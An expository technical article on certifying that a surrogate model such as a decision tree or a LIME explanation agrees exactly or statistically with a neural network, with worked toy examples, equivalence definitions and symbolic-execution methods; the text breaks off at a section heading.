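# Certified equivalence between a neural network and a surrogate model that explains it

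## What is a surrogate model, and why is high measured fidelity not a certificate?

A surrogate model is a simpler model that people read in place of a trained neural network. The network might screen loan applications using thousands of learned numbers that nobody can follow. The surrogate might be a decision tree with a dozen questions, extracted from the network in the hope that it gives the same answers. Reading the tree tells people about the network only if the two models agree. Certifying their equivalence means supplying a proof, or a statistical guarantee, that they agree over a stated set of inputs or a stated distribution. Work on the problem draws on explainable AI, which produces surrogates, and on formal verification, which proves properties of programs and circuits.

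A neural network is a function *f* made of many small units. A common unit is the ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With weights 2 and −1 and bias −1, a neuron turns the input (3, 1) into 2·3 − 1 − 1 = 4, and we say it is on. For the input (1, 3), the sum 2 − 3 − 1 is negative, so the neuron outputs 0 and is off. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. A network that sorts inputs into classes assigns each input to the class with the highest score in the last layer. Training adjusts the weights and biases until these classifications fit a set of labelled examples.

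As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is a single linear formula. Each switch can change the formula, and a hundred neurons allow up to 2^100 on/off combinations. So a person can't understand the network just by reading its weights, even though they describe it completely.

A decision tree classifies an input through a sequence of tests. Each internal node applies one test ("is the income below 30,000?"), each answer leads down a branch, and the leaf at the end gives the class. The path to a leaf reads as an if-then rule, so small trees are a popular choice of surrogate, written *g*, alongside short rule lists and linear models with few terms. The explainer is the procedure that builds the surrogate or computes an explanation from one. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, separates this procedure from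 its output. The distinction is useful because a strange-looking explanation can come from a faulty explainer or a faulty network, and a person looking at it often cannot tell which.

### Weights or queries

How much anyone can establish about a network depends on their access to it. Someone who has the weights can reason about whole regions of inputs, for example by working out the largest value a neuron can take when each input varies within a range. With query access alone, they learn only the network's answer at each input they submit. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) defines a black box as a model that can only be queried, and the term has that meaning here. Other writers also use it for networks whose weights are public but too complicated to understand.

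### Surrogates from samples

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a network using only queries. TREPAN treats extraction as a learning problem, replacing the true labels of the training examples with labels from the network. It then grows a tree, considering at least 1,000 instances at each node before choosing a question. If too few training examples reach a node, TREPAN generates more and queries the network for their labels. It draws each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data, while ensuring that the new examples satisfy the conditions on the path to that node. At each step, TREPAN expands the node with the largest potential gain in agreement, which is the estimated share of inputs that reach the node multiplied by the share of those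 inputs on which the tree and network differ.

Growth stops at a node once the samples leave less than a 5% chance that fewer than 95% of the node's instances share a class. All growth stops when the tree reaches 15 internal nodes, a limit Craven and Shavlik set to keep trees readable.

They judged the result by its fidelity, the share of test examples on which the tree's class matches the network's:

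| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

In the promoter row, the tree and network differ by only three points in accuracy, yet they disagree on about one example in seven because they make different mistakes, so similar accuracy is weak evidence of agreement. The samples were also small. The heart-disease data cover 303 patients, so 94.1% fidelity corresponds to about 18 disagreements, pooled over ten trees from ten separately trained networks.

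LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, gives up on describing the whole network and explains one prediction at a time. To explain why a classifier put a document in some class, LIME deletes words at random, queries the classifier on each mutilated copy, and fits a linear model to the answers, with copies closer to the original counting for more. Formally, for an input *x* it looks for

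$$\underset{g \in G}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where *G* is a family of readable models, Ω penalizes complexity (in practice, a cap on the number of words), π_x measures closeness to *x*, and the loss 𝓛 is the squared difference between *f* and *g* on the sampled copies, weighted by π_x. The words with large coefficients are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a surrogate that fits near *x* need not fit elsewhere, and that if the classifier is highly nonlinear even near *x*, there may be no linear model that fits there. They proposed estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the same perturbed samples used to fit it, which is a lenient test. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling around the input as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. A reader who sees a single list of important words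 would not notice this uncertainty.

### Empirical and faithful surrogates

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, July 2026), a survey, classifies TREPAN and LIME as empirical surrogates because both require agreement on only finitely many instances. It contrasts these with faithful surrogates, which must satisfy *g*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) for every *x* in the domain of interest, where *h* is the survey's notation for the model being explained. The domain can be the whole input space or a part of it, such as a box around some input or the regions that contain plausible data.

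An empirical surrogate may be faithful, but agreement on a sample doesn't establish that, and checking can take a lot of computation. Vidal and Ferry point out that comparing two decision trees is easy, since one can go through their leaves, but deciding whether a single tree matches a given ensemble of trees is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm handles every case in reasonable time.

### Rudin's objection and the price of exactness

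Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts and hospitals should not rely on surrogates at all, because their agreement with the network is only approximate. A surrogate with 90% agreement misdescribes the network 10% of the time, and the person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones. The surrogate also adds a second source of error. When a decision looks wrong, people have two models to troubleshoot, and the explanation may point to the wrong one.

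She also doubts that perfect fidelity is a coherent goal, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. This objection seems too hasty, since a network and a tree can give the same output on every input while only the tree fits on a page. A faithful surrogate can therefore still be informative. But her practical conclusion is fair, because anyone who had such a tree could deploy it instead of the network, at least on the domain where the two agree.

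Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. When features are correlated in this way, a surrogate can reproduce many of the original model's predictions using a feature that the original does not use. Exact agreement on every combination of race, age and criminal record would rule this out, because changing race alone would change the surrogate's prediction but not the original's. Testing agreement only on a sample in which these features are correlated is a much weaker check.

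Rudin recommends training a readable model from the start. She reports that a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Vidal and Ferry agree that readable models are preferable where they work, but say that more complex models predict better in many situations and still need to be explained.

People usually defend approximate surrogates by arguing that exact ones are harder to read. Some of the oldest evidence comes from Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, which dates from the same period as TREPAN but took the opposite approach and used the network's weights. Thrun's network modelled a robot arm mounted on a table, and he wanted rules for which joint angles are safe. His method gives every unit's activation an interval and tightens the intervals by linear programming, a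 standard technique for optimizing under linear constraints. To test a rule such as "every input in this box is safe", it adds the assumption that the output is unsafe. If the intervals then contradict each other, no input in the box can break the rule.

Every rule that passes is a proven statement about the network, and some are quite general. One rule covers 17.1% of all arm configurations and requires only that the second joint be at no more than 90.5 degrees and the third at no more than 27.3. About 11 rules cover half the space, but 10,000 rules, more than anyone would read, still cover only 84.4%. This is because the boundary between safe and unsafe is curved, so the boxes near it have to shrink. Thrun wondered whether compact and accurate rule sets exist for arbitrary networks, and remarked that "neural networks are their own best description".

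Poyiadzi and colleagues describe the choice of surrogate as a trade-off between complexity (how large the surrogate is), fidelity, and coverage (how much of the input space it is meant to describe). In their toy example, a tree of depth 5 with 7 leaves agrees with the black box on 92% of a fine grid of points. A larger tree could agree on more. A tree of the same size could do at least as well on a smaller region, but it would not describe the black box outside that region.

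A less obvious problem with shrinking the region is that it can change the sign of a surrogate's coefficient. In another of their experiments, they kept the network and the input fixed and fitted linear surrogates to neighbourhoods of different radius. The first feature had a positive coefficient in the widest neighbourhood and a negative one in narrower neighbourhoods. A reader could therefore conclude that the feature raises the prediction or that it lowers it, depending on a radius someone else chose.

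Approximate surrogates can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and found that it relied on the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The training data supported this suspicion, since 99% of the examples containing that word were in the atheism class. Occasional errors are acceptable when a surrogate only raises suspicions that someone then checks by other means. Rudin's objection matters when the surrogate is itself the evidence, as when a defendant receives it as the reason for a decision.

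### What 99% agreement leaves open

Researchers have not agreed on how much fidelity is sufficient. Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications proposing measures of explanation quality and counted 34 that compare a surrogate's outputs with the original model's. They note that few measures in the field come with clear thresholds. A higher threshold would not solve the problem, as a small counting example shows.

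Suppose the input consists of 20 yes-or-no answers. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a test set of 1,000 contains less than 0.1% of them. If a surrogate agrees with the network on 990 of the 1,000, its measured fidelity is 99%, whether it matches the network on all of the remaining inputs or none of them.

That second surrogate is contrived, but a milder version can easily occur in practice. Suppose the 1,000 test points are all salaried loan applicants. The network treats self-employed applicants differently, and the surrogate, which does not use employment status, disagrees with it on every one of them. If one applicant in five is self-employed, overall agreement is 0.8 × 99%, or about 79%. Testing 100,000 more salaried applicants would estimate the 99% more precisely but would not measure agreement on self-employed applicants.

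Drawing the test set at random from the population the network will serve helps a good deal, because a group that makes up a fifth of the population will almost certainly appear in the sample. But a group that makes up one in a thousand will be missing from 1,000 random draws with probability 0.999^1000, about 37%. Random draws also don't protect against an input that somebody constructs to make the two models differ.

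A certificate has to cover untested inputs, and there are three ways to get one. The first is to build the surrogate from the network's weights through steps that each preserve the output, so that the two must agree. The second is to take any surrogate, including one from TREPAN, and prove agreement afterwards. A solver searches the domain for a counterexample (an input on which the models differ) and either finds one or proves that none exists. Thrun's test for a single rule is an early, related method. The first two methods normally require the weights. The third needs only queries. It draws random inputs from a distribution and bounds the disagreement statistically, which gives a stated confidence that the models differ on at most a stated share of inputs from that distribution. TREPAN's rule for when to stop at a leaf already gave a small guarantee of this kind, but it covered one leaf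 at a time and held for instances that TREPAN had generated, whose features need not occur together in real data.

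## What exactly can "equivalent" mean?

Every certificate needs a definition of agreement, and researchers use several different ones. Two models can give nearly the same scores and still predict different classes, or predict the same class for every input with very different scores. The differences between definitions are easiest to see with two models small enough to work out by hand.

### The toy network and the toy tree

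The toy network takes two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes one score:

$$N(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-0.5)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

The input goes into class 1 when the score exceeds 0.25, and into class 0 otherwise. The score depends only on the sum *s* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. It is 0 until *s* reaches 0.5, climbs to 0.5 at *s* = 1, and then falls steadily to −0.5 at *s* = 2. It exceeds 0.25 when *s* lies strictly between 0.75 and 1.25, so class 1 is a diagonal band across the square.

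The toy tree tests whether *x*₁ is at least 0.5, then whether *x*₂ is, and gives class 1 when exactly one of them is. Its class-1 region is two smaller squares in the corners at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

At the corners of the unit square, the network's scores are 0 at (0, 0), 0.5 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and −0.5 at (1, 1). So the network computes XOR ("one or the other but not both"), and so does the tree. They also agree at every point of the square whose coordinates are each within 0.2 of a corner's. The coordinates sum to at most 0.4 near (0, 0), at least 1.6 near (1, 1), and between 0.8 and 1.2 near the other two corners. None of these ranges crosses an edge of the network's band, and none of the regions around the corners reaches the tree's cuts at 0.5.

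Further in, the models disagree at some points. At (0.4, 0.4) the network's score is 0.3, which means class 1, while the tree gives class 0. At (0.6, 0.1) the network's score is 0.2, which means class 0, while the tree gives class 1. The disagreements fill six right triangles whose short sides are 0.25 long. There is one in each quarter of the square where the tree gives class 0, and two in each quarter where it gives class 1. Their total area is 6 × 0.25²/2 = 0.1875, or 18.75% of the square.

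| Domain | Share of the square | Same class on every input? |
|---|---|---|
| The four corners | 0% | Yes |
| Boxes of radius 0.2 around the corners | 16% | Yes |
| Boxes of radius 0.25 around the corners | 25% | Depends on how ties are broken |
| The whole square | 100% | No, the classes differ on 18.75% of it |

### The choice of domain

Whether the tree is a good surrogate therefore depends on what the inputs are. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0, the four corners are the whole domain and the tree matches the network exactly. If they are sensor readings, the tree differs from the network on nearly a fifth of the square. Equivalence on a domain implies equivalence on every subset of it, but not on a larger domain.

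Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, reports a case where enlarging the domain changed the verdict. The task was to choose the closing quotation mark that matches the opening one, and the proposed explanation was a short program meant to describe how part of a language model does this. The program agreed with the model on 100% of the examples used to fit or select it. A solver then searched a larger, still bounded domain and found a three-token input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, on which the model chose a single quote and the program a double one. In another experiment, Somani certified a claim about 1,280 listed prompts and also published a counterexample from outside the list. The certificate still holds for the listed prompts, but the counterexample shows that it can't be read as a claim about quotation marks in general.

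Equivalence over a large domain is more useful but harder to achieve. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) argue that a network and a pruned copy, with some neurons or weights removed, will typically choose different classes somewhere in any large region, so equivalence can't be proved there. Earlier work mostly covered only small neighbourhoods of individual data points, which may not be regions anyone cares about. A small tree extracted from a network would probably match it no better than a pruned copy does.

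Vidal and Ferry describe attempts to find a compromise for ensembles of decision trees, which people also want to shrink without changing their predictions. Emine and colleagues (2025) preserve the prediction on every possible input. Yajima and Matsui (2026) preserve it only in a region calibrated to contain a chosen fraction of the data, and Akkerman and colleagues (2026) add the condition that the original ensemble is confident. The narrower guarantee allows more compression, but the smaller ensemble may make any prediction outside the region, and unusual inputs are often the ones people want explained.

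### Equal outputs and close outputs

The strictest relation is exact functional equality, which defines a faithful surrogate: *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in the domain *D*. The formula doesn't specify what counts as the output. The toy network produces a score and the toy tree produces a class, so the two can't be equal until someone converts the score into a class. The pruning method of Emine and colleagues is called "functionally identical", but the constraint Vidal and Ferry give for it preserves only the predicted class, while the vote totals that determine that class may change.

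When both models produce numbers, a tolerance is often more realistic. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, define epsilon-equivalence as

$$\forall x\in D:\; \lVert f(x)-g(x)\rVert_p<\varepsilon,$$

where *p* selects a way to measure the distance between two lists of outputs. With *p* = 1 it is the sum of the differences, with *p* = 2 the ordinary straight-line distance, and with *p* = ∞ the largest single difference. For a classifier with 1,000 outputs, each off by 0.01, the distance is 10 under the first measure and 0.01 under the last. A certificate for *p* = 1 therefore implies one for *p* = ∞ with the same ε, but the reverse fails.

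Exact equality of the outputs implies epsilon-equivalence for every positive ε. Unlike exact equality, epsilon-equivalence isn't transitive. Changing the −2 in the toy network to −1.9, and then to −1.8, moves the score by at most 0.1 each time. For ε = 0.15, the first network is therefore equivalent to the second and the second to the third, but the first and third differ by 0.2 at (1, 1). Combining two certificates of this kind therefore requires adding their tolerances.

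### The same class

For classifiers, people usually care about the decision. Top-1 equivalence requires

$$\forall x\in D:\; \operatorname{argmax}_i f_i(x)=\operatorname{argmax}_i g_i(x),$$

where argmax is the index of the highest score. The toy network fits this format if class 0 has a constant score of 0.25, class 1 has the score *N*, and ties go to class 0. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, recommend epsilon-equivalence for regression, where the output is a quantity, and top-1 equivalence for classification. Exact equality of scores implies top-1 equivalence as long as both models break ties in the same way.

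Close scores do not guarantee the same class. Let *N*′ be the network *N* with the weight −2 changed to −1.9. Its score exceeds that of *N* by 0.1 × ReLU(*s* − 1), which is never more than 0.1. At *s* = 1.26, *N* scores 0.24 and gives class 0, while *N*′ scores 0.266 and gives class 1. The classes differ from *s* = 1.25 to about 1.278, a strip covering about 2% of the square. A tighter tolerance wouldn't rule this out, because at *s* = 1.25 the score of *N* is exactly at the threshold of 0.25, and any change in the weight from −2 towards zero pushes the score over it.

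Matching classes don't guarantee close scores either. Multiplying the score and the threshold by ten, so that class 1 means 10*N* > 2.5, leaves every input's class unchanged. But where *N* is 0.5, the new score is 5, a difference of 4.5. A larger multiplier can make the difference as large as one likes.

Epsilon-equivalence guarantees that the surrogate chooses the same class as the network wherever the network's top score leads every other score by at least 2ε, because each score differs between the two models by less than ε. In the toy network, only the class-1 score differs, so a distance of ε from the threshold is enough. A certificate about scores can therefore also serve as one about classes, provided someone identifies the inputs where the lead is large enough.

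The rule for breaking ties can decide whether an equivalence claim is true. For example, the point (0.75, 0) lies in one of the boxes of radius 0.25 around the corners, and its score is exactly 0.25, which is a tie. If ties go to class 0, the network gives class 0 there but the tree gives class 1, so the equivalence claim is false. The claim would be true if ties went to class 1. Eleftheriadis and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by always giving a tie to the class with the lower index. Teuber and colleagues (2024) instead require any class with the highest score in the first network to have the highest score, possibly tied, in the second. Read literally, a second network that gives every class the same score would satisfy this condition for any first network.

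Eleftheriadis and colleagues also define a stronger relation, top-*k* argsort equivalence, which requires both models to rank the same top *k* classes in the same order. Scores of (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) produce the same complete ranking. Scores of (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) share a winner but not a runner-up, so they are top-1 equivalent but not top-2 equivalent. The runner-up matters when explaining why the network chose one class rather than the next most likely one.

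### A few candidate outputs

A language model gives a score to every token (word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and an explanation may concern only two of them. Somani therefore compares projected decisions. For a set *K* of candidate tokens, the projected decision is

$$d_K(f,x)=\operatorname{argmax}_{t\in K} f_t(x),$$

and the claim is that *d*_K(*f*, *x*) = *d*_K(*g*, *x*) for every *x* in the domain. In the quotation-mark task, *K* holds the single and the double quote. A model that would in fact continue the text with "the" can still pass, as long as it prefers the right quotation mark to the wrong one.

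Top-1 equivalence and agreement on the projected decision, meaning the highest-scoring token in *K*, do not imply each other. Suppose *K* contains the single and double quote, and one model scores "the", single quote and double quote (5, 2, 1). If the other model's scores are (5, 1, 2), both models rank "the" first but differ on the quotation mark. If its scores are (0, 2, 1), the models agree on the quotation mark but differ on the top token. The two relations coincide when the highest-scoring token always belongs to *K* in both models. Agreement on the complete ranking implies agreement on every projected decision.

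Equivalences between projected decisions can be chained, and Somani uses this when part of a model is too hard to give to a solver. A small ReLU network replaces that part. If the small network matches the original on the whole domain, and a program matches the small network on the same domain, the program also matches the original there. With epsilon-equivalence, the second step would loosen the tolerance.

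### Confident inputs only

Most top-1 disagreements between similar models occur near a decision boundary, where the network was unsure anyway. Teuber and colleagues (2024) propose leaving those inputs out. They measure confidence with the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\operatorname{softmax}_i(z)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A second model is δ-top-1 equivalent to a reference network *f* on a region *Y* if the two choose the same class on every input in

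$$\{x\in Y:\ \max_i \operatorname{softmax}_i(f(x))\ge\delta\},$$

with δ between 0.5 and 1. Only the reference network has to be confident, so the relation isn't symmetric. Top-1 equivalence on *Y* implies it for every δ, and a lower δ makes the claim stronger.

The weakness is that confidence depends on the scale of the scores. The toy network's two scores are 0.25 and *N*, and its confidence peaks at about 68%, at the corner (1, 1). With δ = 0.9 no input qualifies, so the toy tree passes without having to match the network on any input. Multiplying both scores by ten leaves all the network's classifications unchanged, but the same tree now fails. At (0.5, 0.5) the scores become 2.5 and 5, which makes the network 92% confident in class 1, while the tree gives class 0.

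Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that a high threshold can make such claims too easy to satisfy, and point to calibration as a remedy. A calibrated network is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. In their experiments, neither of the two verification tools they compared could prove equivalence for three of the networks at any threshold δ below 1 − 10⁻⁷, which they call an "extremely limited guarantee". Readers can't easily judge such a claim unless they also know how many realistic inputs reach the threshold.

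### Right whenever the other is right

Sometimes only one direction matters. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2025), in *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, have in mind compact networks that detect seizures or heart problems on wearable devices. The compact version should be right whenever the original is. If *c* is the correct class throughout a region *D* around some labelled input, the network *f* implies *g* on *D* when

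$$\forall x\in D:\; \operatorname{class}(f(x))=c\ \Rightarrow\ \operatorname{class}(g(x))=c.$$

To prove this, they compare margins. For each rival class *j*, they look for the smallest value over the region of

$$\bigl(g_c(x)-g_j(x)\bigr)-\bigl(f_c(x)-f_j(x)\bigr).$$

If *g* always favours the correct class at least as strongly as *f* does, then *g* is correct whenever *f* is. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since *g* may be correct with a smaller margin. The differences between the networks' margins add up along a chain of networks, so proofs of this form can be combined.

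In the toy example, take the box with *x*₁ from 0.9 to 1 and *x*₂ from 0.1 to 0.3, and suppose that class 1 is correct throughout. *N* misclassifies inputs whose sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is 1.25 or more, while *N*′ misclassifies only those whose sum is about 1.278 or more. The score of *N*′ is never lower than that of *N* on this box, so *N* implies *N*′ there. *N*′ does not imply *N*, because only *N*′ is right at (0.98, 0.28).

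The toy tree gives class 1 on the whole box, so both networks imply it. This would be welcome in a heart monitor, where extra correct answers do no harm, but it is a defect in a surrogate, because a person reading the tree would never learn that *N* gives the wrong class in a corner of the box. Somani's quotation-mark program seems to have failed in the same way. Its answer on the counterexample looks correct for the task, but the claim was that the program matched the model.

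If two models are top-1 equivalent, each implies the other. With two classes the converse also holds, because models that are wrong on the same inputs have only one wrong class to predict. With three classes it can fail. For example, if the correct class is always A while one model always predicts B and the other always predicts C, then each implies the other because neither is ever right.

### Agreement with high probability

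All the relations so far break at a single counterexample. A probabilistic claim allows some, and replaces the domain with a distribution *Q* from which inputs are drawn:

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}\bigl[f(x)\ne g(x)\bigr]\le\eta.$$

Here *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) are the classes. If *Q* is uniform over the square, the toy tree satisfies this with η = 0.1875. If *Q* is uniform over the corner boxes of radius 0.2, η is 0. If *Q* only produces points whose coordinates are both within 0.02 of 0.4, the models always disagree. The distribution matters as much here as the domain did above.

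A probabilistic claim can also include a tolerance on the scores. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, work with simulators of physical systems such as vehicles, where the surrogate predicts how comfortably a simulated run meets a safety requirement. Their first definition requires the prediction to be within δ of the true value for every setting of the simulator. Because such surrogates can be hard to obtain, they relax it to

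$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}\bigl[\,|f(x)-g(x)|\le\delta\,\bigr]\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

*N* and *N*′ differ by more than 0.05 only where the sum exceeds 1.5, a region that covers 12.5% of the square. So under the uniform distribution, *N*′ is a surrogate for *N* with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.125.

For the toy pair, these probabilities are areas that anyone can calculate. For a real network, we have to estimate them from random samples, so the bound comes with a stated confidence. This is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. For example, "at most 2% disagreement, with 99% confidence" allows the models to differ on up to 2% of inputs, and also allows a 1% chance that the bound is wrong.

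Top-1 equivalence on a domain implies zero disagreement under every distribution on that domain, but two models can have zero disagreement under one distribution without being top-1 equivalent. If the toy network gave class 1 at scores of exactly 0.25, the class it gives to points on the lines *s* = 0.75 and *s* = 1.25 would change. A line has no area, so a uniform random draw has probability zero of landing on one, but every point on those lines is a counterexample to top-1 equivalence. On a finite domain, zero disagreement does imply top-1 equivalence if every input has a positive probability.

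### What a complete claim contains

"The tree is 0.1-equivalent to the network" could mean almost any of the above. Notation also varies between papers. The symbol δ is a confidence threshold for Teuber and colleagues, the radius of a neighbourhood for Baninajjar and colleagues, and a tolerance for Fan and colleagues, who use ε for a probability. A claim that others can check therefore has to specify several things.

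An equivalence claim has to identify the two objects it compares. This is easy to get wrong, because people often modify a network to make a proof feasible. Somani's largest experiment certifies part of a network the size of GPT-2, an early language model. Before certifying it, Somani removed the network's normalization layers, replaced attention heads with short programs and adjusted the weights attached to those programs. The proof does not cover how the unmodified network closes quotation marks, as Somani acknowledges.

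A claim of equivalence also has to specify the domain or distribution precisely enough that anyone can tell whether a given input is covered. Somani's prompts are a fixed list with a published digital fingerprint, so nobody can swap one out unnoticed. The claim must also state the relation, including which outputs count and how ties are broken, and its numerical parameters: a tolerance and its norm, a confidence threshold, or a disagreement rate with its statistical confidence.

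The last item is the arithmetic. Solvers usually work with exact numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step, and rounding alone can change the class of an input close enough to a threshold. Somani's proofs apply to a version of the network with exact arithmetic, whose scores differed from the running software's by at most about 10⁻⁸.

A complete claim about the toy pair would be: "For all real *x*₁ and *x*₂ that each lie between 0 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 1, the toy tree gives class 1 if and only if *N*(*x*₁, *x*₂) > 0.25, in exact arithmetic." The working above proves this claim. If "between 0 and 1" replaces the two ranges, the claim is false, and (0.4, 0.4) is a counterexample.

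## Can a network be rewritten as a tree or diagram that is equivalent by construction?

Every ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree, and anyone who has the weights can in principle build it without samples. In exact arithmetic, the tree and the network give the same output for every input. But the tree can have far more nodes than the network has weights, and a single test in it may combine every input feature.

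### One formula per activation pattern

An input's activation pattern shows which ReLU neurons are on and which are off. The network performs the same multiplications and additions on all inputs with the same pattern, so its output on those inputs is one affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.

For a network with one hidden layer, this is easy to write out. Let *W* and *b* be the weights and biases of the hidden layer, and *V* and *c* those of the output layer. For a given pattern, let *S* be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. Then

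$$f(x)=V\,S\,(Wx+b)+c=(VSW)\,x+(VSb+c).$$

The conditions for being in the pattern are affine too. Each neuron's weighted sum must be positive if the neuron is on, and zero or negative if it is off. Together these inequalities define a region with flat sides. In a deeper network, the second layer receives affine functions of the input as long as the first layer's pattern stays the same, so the same argument applies to each later layer in turn.

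This gives a tree whose root tests whether the first neuron is on. The next level tests the second neuron, and so on through the layers. The earlier results determine how each later neuron's input depends on the original features, so every test is an inequality in those features. Each complete path fixes the whole on/off pattern, and its leaf holds the affine formula for that pattern.

The toy network has two neurons and therefore four conceivable patterns. With *s* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ as before, they are:

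| First neuron | Second neuron | Condition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | *s* ≤ 0.5 | 0 |
| on | off | 0.5 < *s* ≤ 1 | *s* − 0.5 |
| on | on | *s* > 1 | 1.5 − *s* |
| off | on | *s* ≤ 0.5 and *s* > 1 | no such input |

The exact tree therefore has three leaves. It asks whether *s* exceeds 0.5, and if so, whether *s* exceeds 1.

The fourth pattern is easy to rule out by eye, but larger networks require a linear program. Here it maximizes *x*₁ + *x*₂ over the square, subject to the condition already on the path, *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 0.5. The maximum is 0.5, but the branch needs more than 1, so no input reaches it and we can remove the branch. Whenever the inequalities on a path contradict each other, some combination of them gives a false statement such as 1 < 0.5, which anyone can check by hand. A full tree for *h* neurons has 2^*h* leaves, and these tests keep only the leaves that some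 input reaches.

To get classes instead of scores, we add the test "is the score above 0.25?" at each leaf. The test is unnecessary at the first leaf, where the score is always 0. At the other two leaves it becomes *s* > 0.75 and *s* < 1.25. These two tests would be enough to describe the band, but the class tree has four. The other two, at *s* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, mark where a neuron switches without changing the class, and an exact tree built this way includes a test for every such switch.

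### Symbolic execution and subtraction

*Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) turns a ReLU network into a tree by symbolic execution, a software-testing technique that runs a program on variables instead of numbers. The procedure tracks the affine function computed so far and the conditions under which it applies. Each layer of weights changes the function. Each ReLU splits the run into two branches. One branch adds the condition that the neuron is on and keeps the function, while the other adds the opposite condition and sets that neuron's output to zero. Schlüter and colleagues prove that the tree computes the same function as the network on every real-valued input.

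They call the result a Typed Affine Decision Structure. It is "typed" because it records how many inputs and outputs it has, so that only matching structures can be combined. It is a "structure" rather than a tree because branches may share parts. Two simplifications shrink it without changing its output. One removes any test whose result follows from earlier results on the path, and the other merges nodes that compute the same function. In the toy class tree, merging removes the test at 0.5, because the later tests would also put any input with *s* below 0.5 in class 0. This leaves three tests, one more than necessary.

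These structures support arithmetic. To subtract structure B from structure A, we attach a copy of B at every leaf of A, subtract B's leaf formulas from A's, and delete the paths that no input can follow. The two networks are equivalent if the result is zero everywhere; otherwise, the result shows every region where they differ and by how much.

The toy network *N* and its variant *N*′ differ in one weight, which is −2 in *N* and −1.9 in *N*′. Each network's tree has three leaves, giving nine combinations, but only three are possible because both networks switch at the same values of *s*. The difference *N* − *N*′ is 0 on two of these and 0.1(1 − *s*) on the third. Merging the two zero cases leaves one test, whether *s* is at most 1. If it is, the networks agree, and otherwise *N*′ is higher by 0.1(*s* − 1).

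The same operation can compare the toy network with the toy tree if it checks whether their classes match instead of subtracting. The tree has four leaves and the network's band divides the square into three parts, which gives twelve combinations. Two of these are impossible, for example because two coordinates below 0.5 cannot add up to 1.25. The models agree on four of the remaining ten and disagree on the other six, which are the triangles from the previous section. The calculation therefore recovers every counterexample, as well as their total area of 18.75%.

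Schlüter and colleagues tried this on two networks trained on a continuous version of XOR, with the same architecture but different training settings. Both came within 0.1 of the right score at every corner of the square, the points that define the task. Their scores differed by more than 0.3 in only eight regions, all near the centre. The networks still chose the same class in the centre, but they disagreed along the borders between classes, where a small difference in score can change the class. The researchers also compared one of the networks with a rule that a person might write by hand, "class 1 if |*x*₁ − *x*₂| is at least 0.5", and obtained an exact map of where this surrogate disagrees with the network.

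Epsilon-equivalence needs one more step. If *A* and *B* are the outputs of two structures, the expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(A-B-\varepsilon)+\mathrm{ReLU}(B-A-\varepsilon)$$

is zero wherever they differ by at most ε and positive elsewhere. For *N* and *N*′ with ε = 0.05, it is positive exactly where *s* exceeds 1.5. (This version tolerates a difference of exactly ε, which the definition of Eleftheriadis and colleagues does not.)

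All these comparisons take time that grows with the product of the two structures' region counts, and the number of regions can be exponential in the size of the network. Schlüter and colleagues concede that solvers currently scale better. However, a difference structure gives all the disagreements, while a solver typically gives one.

### Exact trees for controllers

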